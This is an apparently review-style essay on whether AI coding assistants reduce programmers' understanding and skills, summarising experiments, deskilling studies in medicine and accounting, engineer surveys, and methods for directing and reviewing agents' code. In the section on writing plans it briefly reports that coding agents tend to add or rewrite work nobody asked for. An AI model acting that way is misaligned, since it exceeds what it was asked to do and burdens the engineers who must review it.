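If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical person with the assistant did worse than about 77% of the people without it. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.01), but the size of the effect is uncertain. With 26 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 0.2 (a small effect) to about 1.3 (a very large one).

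People who had the AI assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.39). Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for it. The assistant did help people finish, since four of the 26 without it ran out of time on the second task and nobody with it did.

The gap was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin suspect this is because the group without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. The median participant in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the group with AI. Some errors were specific to Trio. For example, a programmer who starts a function without telling the program to wait for it gets a warning, and has to learn how Trio schedules work to fix it. Bainbridge similarly argued that plant operators learn by dealing with problems themselves.

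This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not preregister the breakdown by question type. *Opinionated Read*, a critical review, also objects that the paper doesn't name the coding platform, so readers can't tell whether it included a debugger. That would be useful to know because the largest effect is on debugging.

In the study, nine people pasted the assistant's code into their files and nine others copied it out by hand. Those who copied by hand took longer and did no better on the quiz, which counts against the idea that typing itself teaches anything. This fits the defenders' view that typing was never the important part. It also fits the more careful version of the critics' view, that writing code teaches people because it forces them to make decisions, which copying doesn't.

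### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people who had the assistant into six patterns of use.

| Pattern | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
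| Asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI, and the twelve in the bottom three rows averaged about 33%. The top group's average isn't enough to conclude that AI does no harm to people who use it to understand things.

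The analysis does not show that the patterns caused the scores, as Anthropic's summary says. Nobody assigned people to the patterns, so stronger programmers may have been more likely to ask conceptual questions, since it takes some knowledge to ask a good one. Splitting any group into high and low scorers will also produce one half that looks fine. The groups are tiny, and the figure of 86% comes from two people. *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* points out that the chart of the patterns shows no ranges or confidence intervals.

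The patterns are more useful as a suggestion for the next experiment. The two people at the top of the table and the four who had the assistant write everything got their code in almost the same way, and differed mainly in whether they asked about it afterwards. Researchers could test whether asking is what helps by telling half of a large group to ask such questions. The result would matter to engineers because asking took only four or five minutes longer.

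In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke objects to people treating Shen and Tamkin's paper as proof that AI makes its users "slower and dumber". The paper doesn't show that participants lost anything they already knew, and Shen and Tamkin acknowledge that participants had less incentive to learn Trio than if their jobs had required it. The researchers also told everybody to work as fast as possible. This resembles some workplaces, but it probably encouraged people to hand the work to the AI.

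### Understanding one's own program

Knowing Trio is a skill that engineers can take to their next job. They also need to know the particular program they are working on.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Nishant Balepur and colleagues tested this second kind of knowledge. They had 54 computer science students build a web page for "zic-zac-zoe", a version of noughts and crosses in which players place two symbols a turn on a five-by-five board. The students had up to 50 minutes, and the researchers didn't mention that they would ask about the code afterwards.

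Half of the students, chosen at random, worked with an agent that edited their files and showed them each change to accept or reject. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of a few lines, so they had to write the program themselves. Both tools used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers chose a limited chatbot over no AI partly because bans are hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's earlier pilot studies, 35% of the people forbidden to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after an explicit warning.

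Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Beginners did as well as experienced students when they used the agent, but not when they used the chatbot. Each student then answered 12 questions that a language model had written about that student's code. Students could see only the snippets quoted in the questions.

| Question | With the agent | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
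| Which of these names and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Averaged over the four types, the students with the agent scored about 67% and the others about 84%. The gap is widest on recognising one's own snippet, but this is the least worrying difference because the two snippets do the same thing. A student who picks the wrong one has forgotten how the code looks but may still understand it. Over the last two rows alone, the gap is about 12 points instead of 17.

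The third row is harder to dismiss. Students with the agent were much worse at saying what a piece of code is for, a skill close to the first of Naur's three abilities, explaining how a program relates to the world. They were just as good at predicting what a change would do, which is closer to what an engineer needs when something breaks. The researchers suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that students with the agent had learned how the page behaves without learning the code.

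Next, every student had 20 minutes to extend their own program using only the chatbot. They had to add a new way of winning, colour the symbols and add a reset button. Students who had used the agent did about 4 percentage points better, well within the range of chance (the 95% interval runs from −16 to +24). The researchers split this small difference into parts, on a scale where 1 means meeting every requirement:

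total effect = effect of better starting code + effect of weaker understanding + the rest

0.038 = 0.177 − 0.204 + 0.065

On these estimates, students with the agent had a better program to extend but understood it less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The estimates of the two separate effects are less reliable than the estimate of the total effect, because the researchers randomised which tool each student used but not how good the student's code was or how well the student understood it. The estimates adjust for a web programming test that students took beforehand, but more diligent students, for example, could still both understand their code better and extend it better.

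How closely this task resembles work is also debatable, because an engineer who needs to extend a program will normally use an agent again, and the students could not. The loss of understanding that the experiment measured matters to anyone who has to decide whether the agent's next change is right, but it may not matter if agents take over the understanding as well, as some people expect.

### Does careful reviewing help?

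The students with the agent reviewed its changes in very different ways. The six who at some point let changes through simply by typing their next prompt averaged 62% on the questions about their code, the 20 who at some point accepted all the changes with one click averaged 66%, and the seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78%. (Many students did more than one of these.)

The careful reviewers had also done better on the web programming test, so some of their advantage probably came from knowing more to begin with. Even they scored below the 84% average of the students with the chatbot. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing whether reviewing can replace writing. It suggests that reviewing partly can, but only tentatively, because the result comes from seven people who chose for themselves how to review.

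The students' prompts are a slightly better clue, because the groups had similar scores on the earlier test. The 25 students who at some point copied the requirements into a prompt averaged 65%. The nine who turned a requirement into technical instructions, such as which page element should show the game's status, averaged 74%. Writing such instructions requires a design decision, and defenders of agents would predict the higher score because they think people who make the decisions keep the understanding.

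Students who used the agent knew that they understood less, but preferred it anyway because it was quick and easy. "I didn't have to think at all," one wrote. Engineers may therefore keep using agents this way even when they know that they understand less as a result.

### Finding planted errors

If understanding code matters because people have to catch mistakes in it, planting mistakes is a direct test. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) did this with 35 students, academics and professional developers in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. Each participant wrote one short Java method by hand, produced another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of a third task. The researchers then put four small faults into each of the participant's two methods, such as changing a plus to a minus or shifting a limit by one, and five into a solution to the third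 task that the participant had never seen. They did not reveal until the end that the study was about understanding.

Everybody worked in all three ways, so the researchers could compare each person with themselves, which makes the experiment more precise than its size suggests. Participants found 88.5% of the faults in code they had written, 80% in code they had produced with the assistant and 66.9% in code that was new to them. After adjusting for task, task order and experience, they needed about 33, 42 and 87 seconds per fault, respectively.

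People therefore understood the assistant's code less well than their own, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). They understood it far better than a stranger's code. Compared with reading a stranger's code, prompting gave people about 60% of the advantage that writing did in the share of faults found, and more than 80% in speed. This result is milder than that of *(Im)Paired Programming*, perhaps because each program was a single method that anyone could read in a minute or two.

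Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in their own methods, but for only 34% of those they found in the assistant's. Memory of exact lines fades within weeks, so the advantage of having written the code might fade too. It might last, though, if people forget the lines but remember the reasons for them. The test came in the same session as the programming, so it can't show whether the advantage lasts.

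Participants saved much more time with the assistant than they lost. They took about 14.5 minutes with it and nearly 25 without it, and then needed about 30 seconds longer to search its code for faults. In a real system, though, weaker understanding slows people down every time they return to the code, and faults often lie in how several parts fit together.

As in the other experiments, the average does not show how understanding varied with effort. Oertel and colleagues found significantly weaker understanding among people who relied heavily on the assistant and engaged little with the task. One participant described checking the assistant's code as "tests pass, zap, done". Some of these people may not have realized that they understood the code less well, because 18 of the 33 who rated their own understanding gave both pieces of code the same rating.

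### Small studies that found no difference

Some experiments find no loss of understanding. Oertel and colleagues cite one by Alakmeh and colleagues, in which 21 participants showed no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. In another, by Qiao and colleagues, 15 people worked in an existing codebase. GitHub's assistant Copilot helped them do more but did not improve their understanding of the code. People who checked their work often understood more.

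Studies of this size would miss most real effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, a study comparing two separate groups needs about

n = 16 / d²

people in each group. For an effect as large as Shen and Tamkin's, that is about 29. If Alakmeh and colleagues had put ten or eleven people in each group, they would have had only about one chance in three of detecting such an effect. A null result from a study like this hardly changes the picture.

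The formula also gives some reason to distrust the positive results. Small studies reach significance only when the measured effect is large, so the published effects are probably overestimates. Shen and Tamkin's last pilot, with 20 people, found a gap of d = 1.7, and they allowed for this problem by assuming a true effect half that size when they planned their main study.

### What usage data and experiments can each show

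AI companies have records of millions of conversations in which people use AI productively, while many experiments find that people learn less when they use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) argues that these findings are compatible because they concern different quantities, a problem Fan calls the stock–formation gap. A person is in the "stock" state in a field if they have already built most of their ability and use AI to apply it, and in the "formation" state if they are still building it. The same person can be in different states in different fields. For example, an engineer with ten years' experience who is new to the Python library Trio is in formation for Trio.

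Let Y be what a person produces with AI's help, and K₀ and K₁ what they can do without help before and after a period of using it. What they learned is then

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

Usage records show output, mostly from skilled people, but not how their knowledge changes. Experiments measure changes in knowledge, but with at most about a thousand people at a time, mostly students. So if a company's engineers finish more tasks with agents, that doesn't show whether they are learning more, less or nothing.

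Fan also distinguishes the kind of help that researchers assign from the share of the thinking that a person actually does. Shen and Tamkin assigned people to work with or without the assistant, and the six patterns describe how much of the thinking people did. The students who built zic-zac-zoe were assigned the agent or the chatbot, and how they reviewed changes was part of the thinking they did. Of the studies Fan reviewed, three randomised the design of the help and none randomised how much of the thinking people did. The common advice to ask AI for explanations and to review its work closely therefore still rests mostly on correlations.

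The framework needs one addition to cover software engineers, because Fan's K is ability in a field, which doesn't include knowledge of a particular program. An engineer whose general skill is fully formed still starts each new system knowing nothing about it, and so is in formation again for that system.

### Evidence from outside programming

Experiments in other fields show that AI's effect on learning can go either way. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school math students. An ordinary GPT-4 tutor raised their practice scores by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss on the exam. The researchers assigned the kind of help at random, so the trial is much stronger evidence that a tool's design matters than the six patterns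 are.

In Contractor and Reyes's study of 211 students, having had an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. Students who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained most, and those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In trials with 1,222 people, Liu and colleagues found a loss overall (d of about −0.42), mostly among people who had asked for solutions. Barcaui tested 120 students 45 days later, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the usual way, which suggests that such losses don't always fade within weeks.

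Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, looked more closely at the role of effort. They gave 124 adults puzzles that required working out the order of six objects from clues. In the middle phase, some participants could accept a small penalty to have a simulated AI reveal the position of one object. The AI was always right and never explained anything, so it resembled an assistant that only hands over code.

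People improved in every group, but least where AI help was cheap. Correct placements per minute rose by 1.95 for people without AI, 1.66 where help was expensive and 1.32 where it was cheap. The evidence for a difference between the no-AI and cheap-help groups is weak, since it passes only a lenient test (one-sided, p < 0.10). A third of the participants had no AI available, and another 33 could have asked for help but never did.

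People who spent a larger share of their time thinking before they asked for help improved more, although the link was weak and Wu and colleagues did not assign thinking time at random. How often people asked did not predict how much they improved. If thinking first does help, an engineer who works on a problem for a while before turning to an agent may lose little by using it often.

### Longer periods and larger numbers

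Hour-long experiments can't show what happens over a career. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for practising and competing at programming puzzles, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so the study looked for signs of it in their practice, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users whose signs of AI use were one standard deviation stronger improved their competition rating by about 18 points less, about 6% of the average gain. Among users who had also reached elite contests that ban AI, the link was smaller and not statistically significant.

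Yao suggests that some people let AI replace their practice while others use it to practise better, and that contests without AI select the second group. This is possible, but inferring this behaviour from first-attempt solutions is guesswork, since good programmers also produce them without AI. People can also cheat with AI in Codeforces contests, so the rating is a poor measure of unaided skill in the years that matter.

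Yao cites an experiment that comes closer to professional work, in which Autor and colleagues studied practising patent lawyers for three months. AI improved the drafts the lawyers wrote with it. On a later task without AI, the senior lawyers who had used it beat the control group, while the juniors did no better than the control group on average. The juniors' scores were more often either poor or good, which suggests that AI taught some of them and did the work for others. If software engineers are similar, experiments on students and on people new to a library will overstate the harm to experienced engineers.

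### A test on engineers' own code

Together, the programming experiments make it fairly likely that people who have an AI write their code understand it less, at least for the first hour. They don't show how long the difference lasts, whether directing the AI carefully removes it, or whether it holds for professionals working on systems they know.

The experiments also used old models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the small open model that Oertel and colleagues used are far weaker than the agents engineers had by late 2026. Newer agents write much larger changes with less input, which gives people fewer occasions to think, and Shen and Tamkin expect this to make the loss worse. But newer agents might also explain their work better, and experiments on the older tools can't show which effect is stronger.

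Comparing whole teams for a year would be the fullest test, but a study that randomised single changes could settle much of this in a few months. Suppose 100 professional engineers at several companies each made 12 changes to their own systems, randomly assigned to be written by hand, directed closely or made with an agent in the usual way. When directing closely, the engineers would write down the design first and explain each part of the result to a colleague before releasing it. Comparing close direction with usual use would come close to randomising whether engineers think a change through, which Fan found no study had done. With 400 changes made in each way, the study could detect an effect of about d = 0.2, much smaller than the one Shen and Tamkin found. The researchers would need to record the engineers' screens, because so many participants in the pilots used AI when they weren't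 allowed to.

About six weeks after each change, the researchers would test the engineer on Naur's three abilities and on finding a fault planted in a copy of the system. Half of these tests should allow an agent and half should not. Every experiment described here took away all or most of the AI before testing people. That shows what the engineer understands without help, but the company also needs to know how well the engineer and the agent work together.

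Engineers might understand changes less well when they closely direct an AI to write them than when they write them themselves. If the difference disappeared when they had an agent to help, the loss of understanding would be real but would matter only when the agent was wrong or unavailable. If they did worse even with an agent's help, the critics would be right that engineers have to write at least some of the code themselves.

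## Whether experienced engineers lose or gain skills

Those experiments are weak evidence about engineers who were already good and have used agents for months. The best evidence on experienced people comes from other occupations.

### Endoscopists on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera on a flexible tube to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

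*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks suspected growths on the screen. Some colonoscopies were still done without it after its introduction because the centres were taking part in a trial that switched it on or off depending on the date. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been doctors for 27.6 years on average.

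Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms.

The study had no comparison group of endoscopists without the tool, so other changes that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, saw it fall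 by about 12 points.

On days with the tool, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below their rate before they had it. Chance could explain the difference. But if the tool helps, as many trials suggest, the lower rate is a sign that something else changed. The patients or the workload may have been different, or the endoscopists may have become worse at searching, both on days with the tool and on days without it, and the tool made up for only about half of the loss.

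Even if the tool caused the fall, three months seems too short for such experienced doctors to lose an ability. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that they came to rely on the tool and were less motivated and focused without it. That would be a change of habit, which is just as bad for the patient but should be easier to reverse.

A Norwegian trial supports this reading. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 endoscopists performed before they had a similar tool, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations that found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

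| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the tool than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on some days while researchers measured their unaided work on others. It's also possible that the experienced Norwegians kept their skills because they didn't rely on the tool, which never improved their results. Engineers are more like the Polish doctors, since they switch between an agent's judgement and their own every day.

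*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. Budzyń and colleagues, who ran that study, described it as a way to generate hypotheses when they replied to several letters about it. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that the doctors' skill had shifted to other tasks. If a tool reliably spots growths, they wrote, doctors may practise spotting less and pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do next. This is plausible, but the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else.

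### Accountants after their software was withdrawn

The accountants' case shows what can happen over a decade. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied a Finnish company that had used specialised software to calculate depreciation, which spreads the cost of an asset such as a computer over the years it is used. Finnish rules let a company depreciate an asset differently in its accounts and its tax return, and the differences pile up if nobody reconciles them. The software reconciled them automatically, without AI, until the company replaced it in 2015 with a general accounting system that did not.

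Managers asked the accountants what the new system should do, but the accountants didn't know everything the old one had been doing. The company left out the function that allocated the differences, which somebody had called a "luxury feature". By the time the accountants noticed, two years of allocations were missing.

The evidence that accountants lost skills is weaker than Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills* suggests when it describes a group who had forgotten several routine tasks. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed 13 accountants and their manager, but only three of them had used both systems: the manager, one accountant who had forgotten how to do the work by hand, and another who had never learned, which is never-skilling. Nobody tested their skills before the software was introduced or after it was removed.

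The accountants did recover. They studied the regulations, copied the old software's forms into a spreadsheet to work out its logic, wrote manuals and took courses. For the hardest cases they paid the old software's maker for advice, which was possible only because someone elsewhere still understood the work.

The accountants had not noticed the loss while the software worked, because its results were reliable and the tax office never complained. A later paper, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), concludes that neither workers nor managers may be aware that automation is eroding skills. Coding agents still make enough mistakes to remind engineers what they have forgotten, but those reminders will become rarer as agents improve. The evidence from software engineering consists mostly of engineers' own reports, so it may miss losses they have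 not noticed.

### What engineers say they are losing

Addy Osmani, a software engineer, thinks his judgement came from thousands of small "reps", such as debugging failures, reviewing other people's code and living with designs that looked good until a real system exposed their flaws. In *Agentic Skill Decay* (Osmani, 2026), he argues that engineers who use agents can skip much of this work and may learn nothing from a finished task. This is especially likely when everything goes right, since mistakes make him stop and ask what he missed. If so, engineers will learn less as agents improve, unless they set out to learn.

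Osmani is mostly concerned with engineers who are still acquiring skills. Despite his essay's title, he does not report that his own skills have decayed. He gives the example of 3D graphics, where he isn't an expert and asks the agent to explain what it has built.

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). Respondents reported using Claude in 59% of their work on average and recalled using it in 28% a year earlier, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work.

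Some engineers described losing what they used to learn by accident. An engineer who debugs a hard problem by hand reads documentation and code that don't help solve it but do help them understand the system. Claude goes straight to the fault, so the engineer misses that reading. One engineer used to explore every setting of a new tool and could answer colleagues' questions about it instantly, but now has to ask the AI.

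Others accepted the loss or denied that it mattered. One said they were "for sure atrophying" as an engineer but thought the skills would come back if needed. Another said they had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well. A third objected that worrying about getting rusty assumes coding will one day go back to how it was.

The paradox of supervision, that overusing Claude may erode the skills needed to check it, is harder to dismiss. One engineer worried less about losing the skills than about no longer being able to use AI safely. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented junior. The engineer said only someone with experience would have recognised it as a problem. To stay sharp, some engineers occasionally solve a problem by hand even when they know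 Claude could do it.

Anthropic quotes these views but doesn't count how many people held each. The answers weren't anonymous and Anthropic sells Claude, so its staff had some reason to praise the tool. This makes their admissions of fading skill more credible than their claims to have become more productive. But nobody tested whether the people who felt rusty had lost skill, or whether the confident ones were right.

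### What engineers say they are gaining

The same staff also said they could work in more areas. Back-end engineers were building user interfaces, and researchers were making their own charts and dashboards. The staff estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not have happened without it.

Microsoft's developers gave similar accounts a year later. In August 2026, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked developers there whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before. They sorted 331 answers into three groups:

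- Familiar work done faster (45%).
- Work that had been out of reach or not worth the effort (36.9%).
- New kinds of work, such as directing agents, setting standards for them and building tools for them to use (12.4%).

The remaining 5.7% named no specific task. More than half of these developers had over ten years' experience.

The question covered only gains, so the survey can't show whether developers also lost anything. Only 8.9% of the people invited replied, and they may have been more enthusiastic about AI than those who didn't.

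The second group matters most for skill. About two-thirds of it (24.2% of all answers) described work that needed knowledge, skills or capacity the developer lacked. One developer had never had time to learn React, a library for building user interfaces, but was now contributing to user interfaces. This developer can do more with an agent, but might do no better than before without one. Choudhuri and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that developers first gain "reach, which is not yet understanding". Those who never gain that understanding may become what they call "hollow orchestrators", who approve work they can no longer judge. This warning is based on theory and earlier research, and the survey didn't measure how many developers fit the description.

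Developers can also learn from AI. In 35.3% of the answers, they said they understood or learned things faster, such as getting to know an unfamiliar codebase in half an hour instead of several days. That half hour may teach them enough to start work, but less than they would have learned in those days. The best evidence of real gains in skill is still the experiment on patent lawyers, in which seniors who had used AI for three months then did better without it than seniors who had not used it.

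Engineers' time has also shifted from writing code towards checking it. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Annie Vella and Kelly Blincoe surveyed 95 engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. In the second round, 82% of all respondents said they spent less time writing code. Vella and Blincoe also averaged each person's ratings for reviewing, testing and debugging, and subtracted the average for designing, writing and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). The difference grew from 0.26 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, a shift towards checking that would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.006).

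On average, engineers reported spending less time on testing and debugging than they would have without AI, but their time writing code had fallen further. Vella and Blincoe think some of the missing effort went into what they call supervisory engineering work, which means directing the AI, judging its output and correcting it. Engineers may not have counted this as reviewing or testing.

In both rounds, 84% of the engineers felt more productive, but the share who said AI had made their concentration, mental effort or feedback worse rose from 14% to 27%. The questionnaires also asked about skills, but Vella and Blincoe don't report those answers in this paper. The second round ended before most engineers used agents, so the move towards checking has probably gone further since.

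### Which skills supervision needs

These reports agree fairly well on which skills engineers practise less and which they practise more.

| Skill | What engineers report | Needed to supervise agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering syntax and writing routine code | Fading | Mostly not, as long as they can still read it |
| Tracing a hard fault to its cause | Less practice | Yes |
| Detailed knowledge of tools and of the system | Fading | Yes, at least for the system |
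| Working outside their speciality | Growing, with AI's help | They need enough knowledge to check the result |
| Specifying work and directing agents | Growing | Yes |
| Reviewing code | More of their effort, though no one has measured whether they do it better | Yes |

*Technology-induced erosion of skills*, by Penttinen, a co-author of the accounting studies, argues that people must let obsolete skills go to benefit from a technology, but that losing skills becomes a problem when workers are still accountable for tasks they don't understand well enough. By that standard, engineers can forget a language's punctuation if they can read the code and an agent can write it. Losing the ability to trace a fault is a problem, because they can't tell whether an agent has found the real cause. At the online shop, an agent might explain the second charge by saying that the nightly program ran twice.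 To doubt this, an engineer has to know that a refund should cancel the remaining payments.

If agents became as reliable at debugging as compilers are at translating code, losing the skill of debugging would be as harmless as not reading a compiler's output. Until then, the skills that matter most for catching agents' mistakes are among those engineers say they practise less.

AI may take over even the work in which engineers are gaining skill, such as design. Anthropic's staff said they usually kept design for themselves, but the share of their Claude Code sessions that involved design or planning rose from 1% to 10% in six months.

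### Testing engineers without AI

Repeated tests could settle much of this. Most engineers already use agents, so researchers can no longer test them before they start, as the Norwegian trial did with its endoscopists. But they could still randomly assign half of a group of engineers to work without agents one day a week while the other half worked as usual. Both groups would take tests every six months for two years, with new tasks of similar difficulty each time.

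The main test should be finding faults planted in agents' code, since this is the skill that supervision depends on. Suppose engineers who practise find 80% of the faults and the researchers want to detect a fall to 75% among the others. For proportions, each group needs to look for about

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / δ²

faults in each round, where p is the average of the two rates and δ is the difference between them. With p = 0.775 and δ = 0.05, n is about 1,116, so 100 engineers per group could do it with 12 faults each. A real study would need somewhat more, because one engineer's results are not independent of one another.

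The results would show that agents cause skill loss only if the engineers who worked as usual declined relative to those who practised, and were still worse after a few days of working by hand. A decline that disappears that quickly is only rustiness. Both groups should take the tests with and without an agent, as in the trial on engineers' own code. If the engineers who worked as usual caught fewer faults even with an agent's help, the paradox of supervision would be real.

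Finding volunteers for the trial might be hard, since METR has found that developers avoid working without AI. Companies could use the Polish centres' method and switch the agents off on set dates.

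## How engineers direct AI tools and check what they produce

Engineers remain responsible for their software even if they are losing the skills that would help them check it. Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray (2026), in *Skills for the future software profession*, report on two round-tables of researchers and industrial engineers. They expect programmers to stay liable for the correctness, security and legal compliance of code even when an agent has written both the code and its tests. Engineers at a large Danish software company already feel this burden. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people there a year after the company began adopting AI and found what they call accountability anxiety. Checking became a strain when people had to understand the AI's code well enough to vouch for it.

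To take responsibility for code, an engineer needs good reasons to believe that it does what it should. Reading every line can provide them, but so can other methods, and they catch different mistakes. One function from the online shop can be used to compare them. It takes a sum in whole cents and a number of instalments, and returns the amount of each instalment. The obvious way to write it is to divide and ignore any remainder. For 100 cents in four instalments this gives 25 each, which is right. For three instalments it gives 33 each, or 99 in total, so the shop loses a cent and its books don't balance.

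### Writing the plan

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use AI agents on their own projects, then studied 102 Reddit threads on the subject. The developers put most of their instructions in a written plan, which they often revised several times with an AI's help before letting the agent start.

The more careful plans set limits as well as goals. One developer tells the agent which files it may change, how the result should behave and what it must not touch. Others list things the agent should not start or rewrite, because agents tend to add work nobody asked for. Some have the agent interview them about the feature until it has no more questions. One writes pseudocode (an outline of the program in informal language) for the agent to fill in, partly to make sure they know the design.

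"Split the price into equal instalments" would be a bad plan for the shop, since 100 cents doesn't divide evenly into three. A good plan might include an example of the right answer, such as 34, 33 and 33 cents. The engineer would have to think of a price that doesn't divide evenly, or the agent would have to ask about one.

A plan gives everyone a standard for judging the code, but it can't show that the code meets the standard. It also leaves gaps, and one of the 19 developers said the agent's guesses about them show up only in review. Park and colleagues did not measure whether better plans lead to fewer faults. They also chose the threads with the most talk of supervision, so the developers they studied are probably more careful than most.

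### Splitting the work

Many developers also break work into smaller pieces than they would when coding by hand. An engineer can check a small piece thoroughly, and the agent has less to keep track of. Essence of Software, a site on software design, goes further and recommends building programs from modules that don't depend on one another. An agent can then write one module without reading the rest of the codebase, and what an engineer has established about that module stays true when other modules change.

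At the shop, this means the checkout, the refund code and the monthly statements all use one function to split sums. If the agent wrote a separate calculation for each, the checkout might charge 34, 33, 33 while the refund code calculated 33, 33, 34. Each calculation would look correct to someone reading only that one.

Splitting a task doesn't help with faults that lie between the pieces, such as the refund code's failure to cancel the remaining instalments. Giving each piece to a different agent can make the problem worse. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of industrial and academic evidence, describes a test with more than 600 collaborative coding tasks. Agents that had to cooperate succeeded about 30% less often than agents that did both halves alone, often because they misunderstood what their partner was doing.

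### Reading the changes

Developers discussed review more than any other activity. Park and colleagues tagged 1,114 excerpts in a sample of 30 threads, of which 366 were about review and 73 were about watching the agent while it works. Several of the 19 developers left the agent alone until it finished, and one said he might watch YouTube in the meantime. Leaving the agent alone seems sensible, because people are bad at monitoring a process in which little happens.

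Reading the code is the most general way to check it, because a reader can notice any kind of problem, including poor design, needless code or a missing case. It is also unreliable. In a study by Oertel and colleagues, people missed about a fifth of the faults planted in an assistant's code, even though they were reading short methods, and agents now change a dozen files at a time.

Reading is also slow. For *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, participants had up to ten minutes to review each file, and the files averaged 77 lines. That allows

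77 lines / 10 minutes = 7.7 lines a minute, or 462 an hour

The rate of 462 lines an hour comes from the time the researchers allowed, not a measured speed, but it gives a rough scale. Anthropic's agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, according to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026). At 462 lines an hour, one person would need 216 hours, or 27 eight-hour days, to read it once. At $100 an hour, the reading would cost about $21,600, more than the writing. An engineer who spent half of each day reading would get through about 1,850 lines a day.

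Engineers who review AI-written code are tempted to approve it out of habit. Andrej Karpathy wrote that he always accepted the AI's changes and no longer read them, though he was more careful with code that mattered to him. Participants in the round-tables saw developers accept AI-written code with little scrutiny. Roychoudhury and colleagues conclude that human review is an unreliable safeguard.

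The evidence on habit is mixed. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study by Sabouri and colleagues in which developers accepted suggestions easily but eventually kept only 52% of them. Bhati describes a Stanford collection of 6,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which 44% of the agents' code survived into the changes that users saved, and users corrected or interrupted the agent in 44% of their turns. Developers may therefore approve some code quickly and filter it later. But they can only filter out the errors they notice, and they won't notice a missing cent just by using the checkout.

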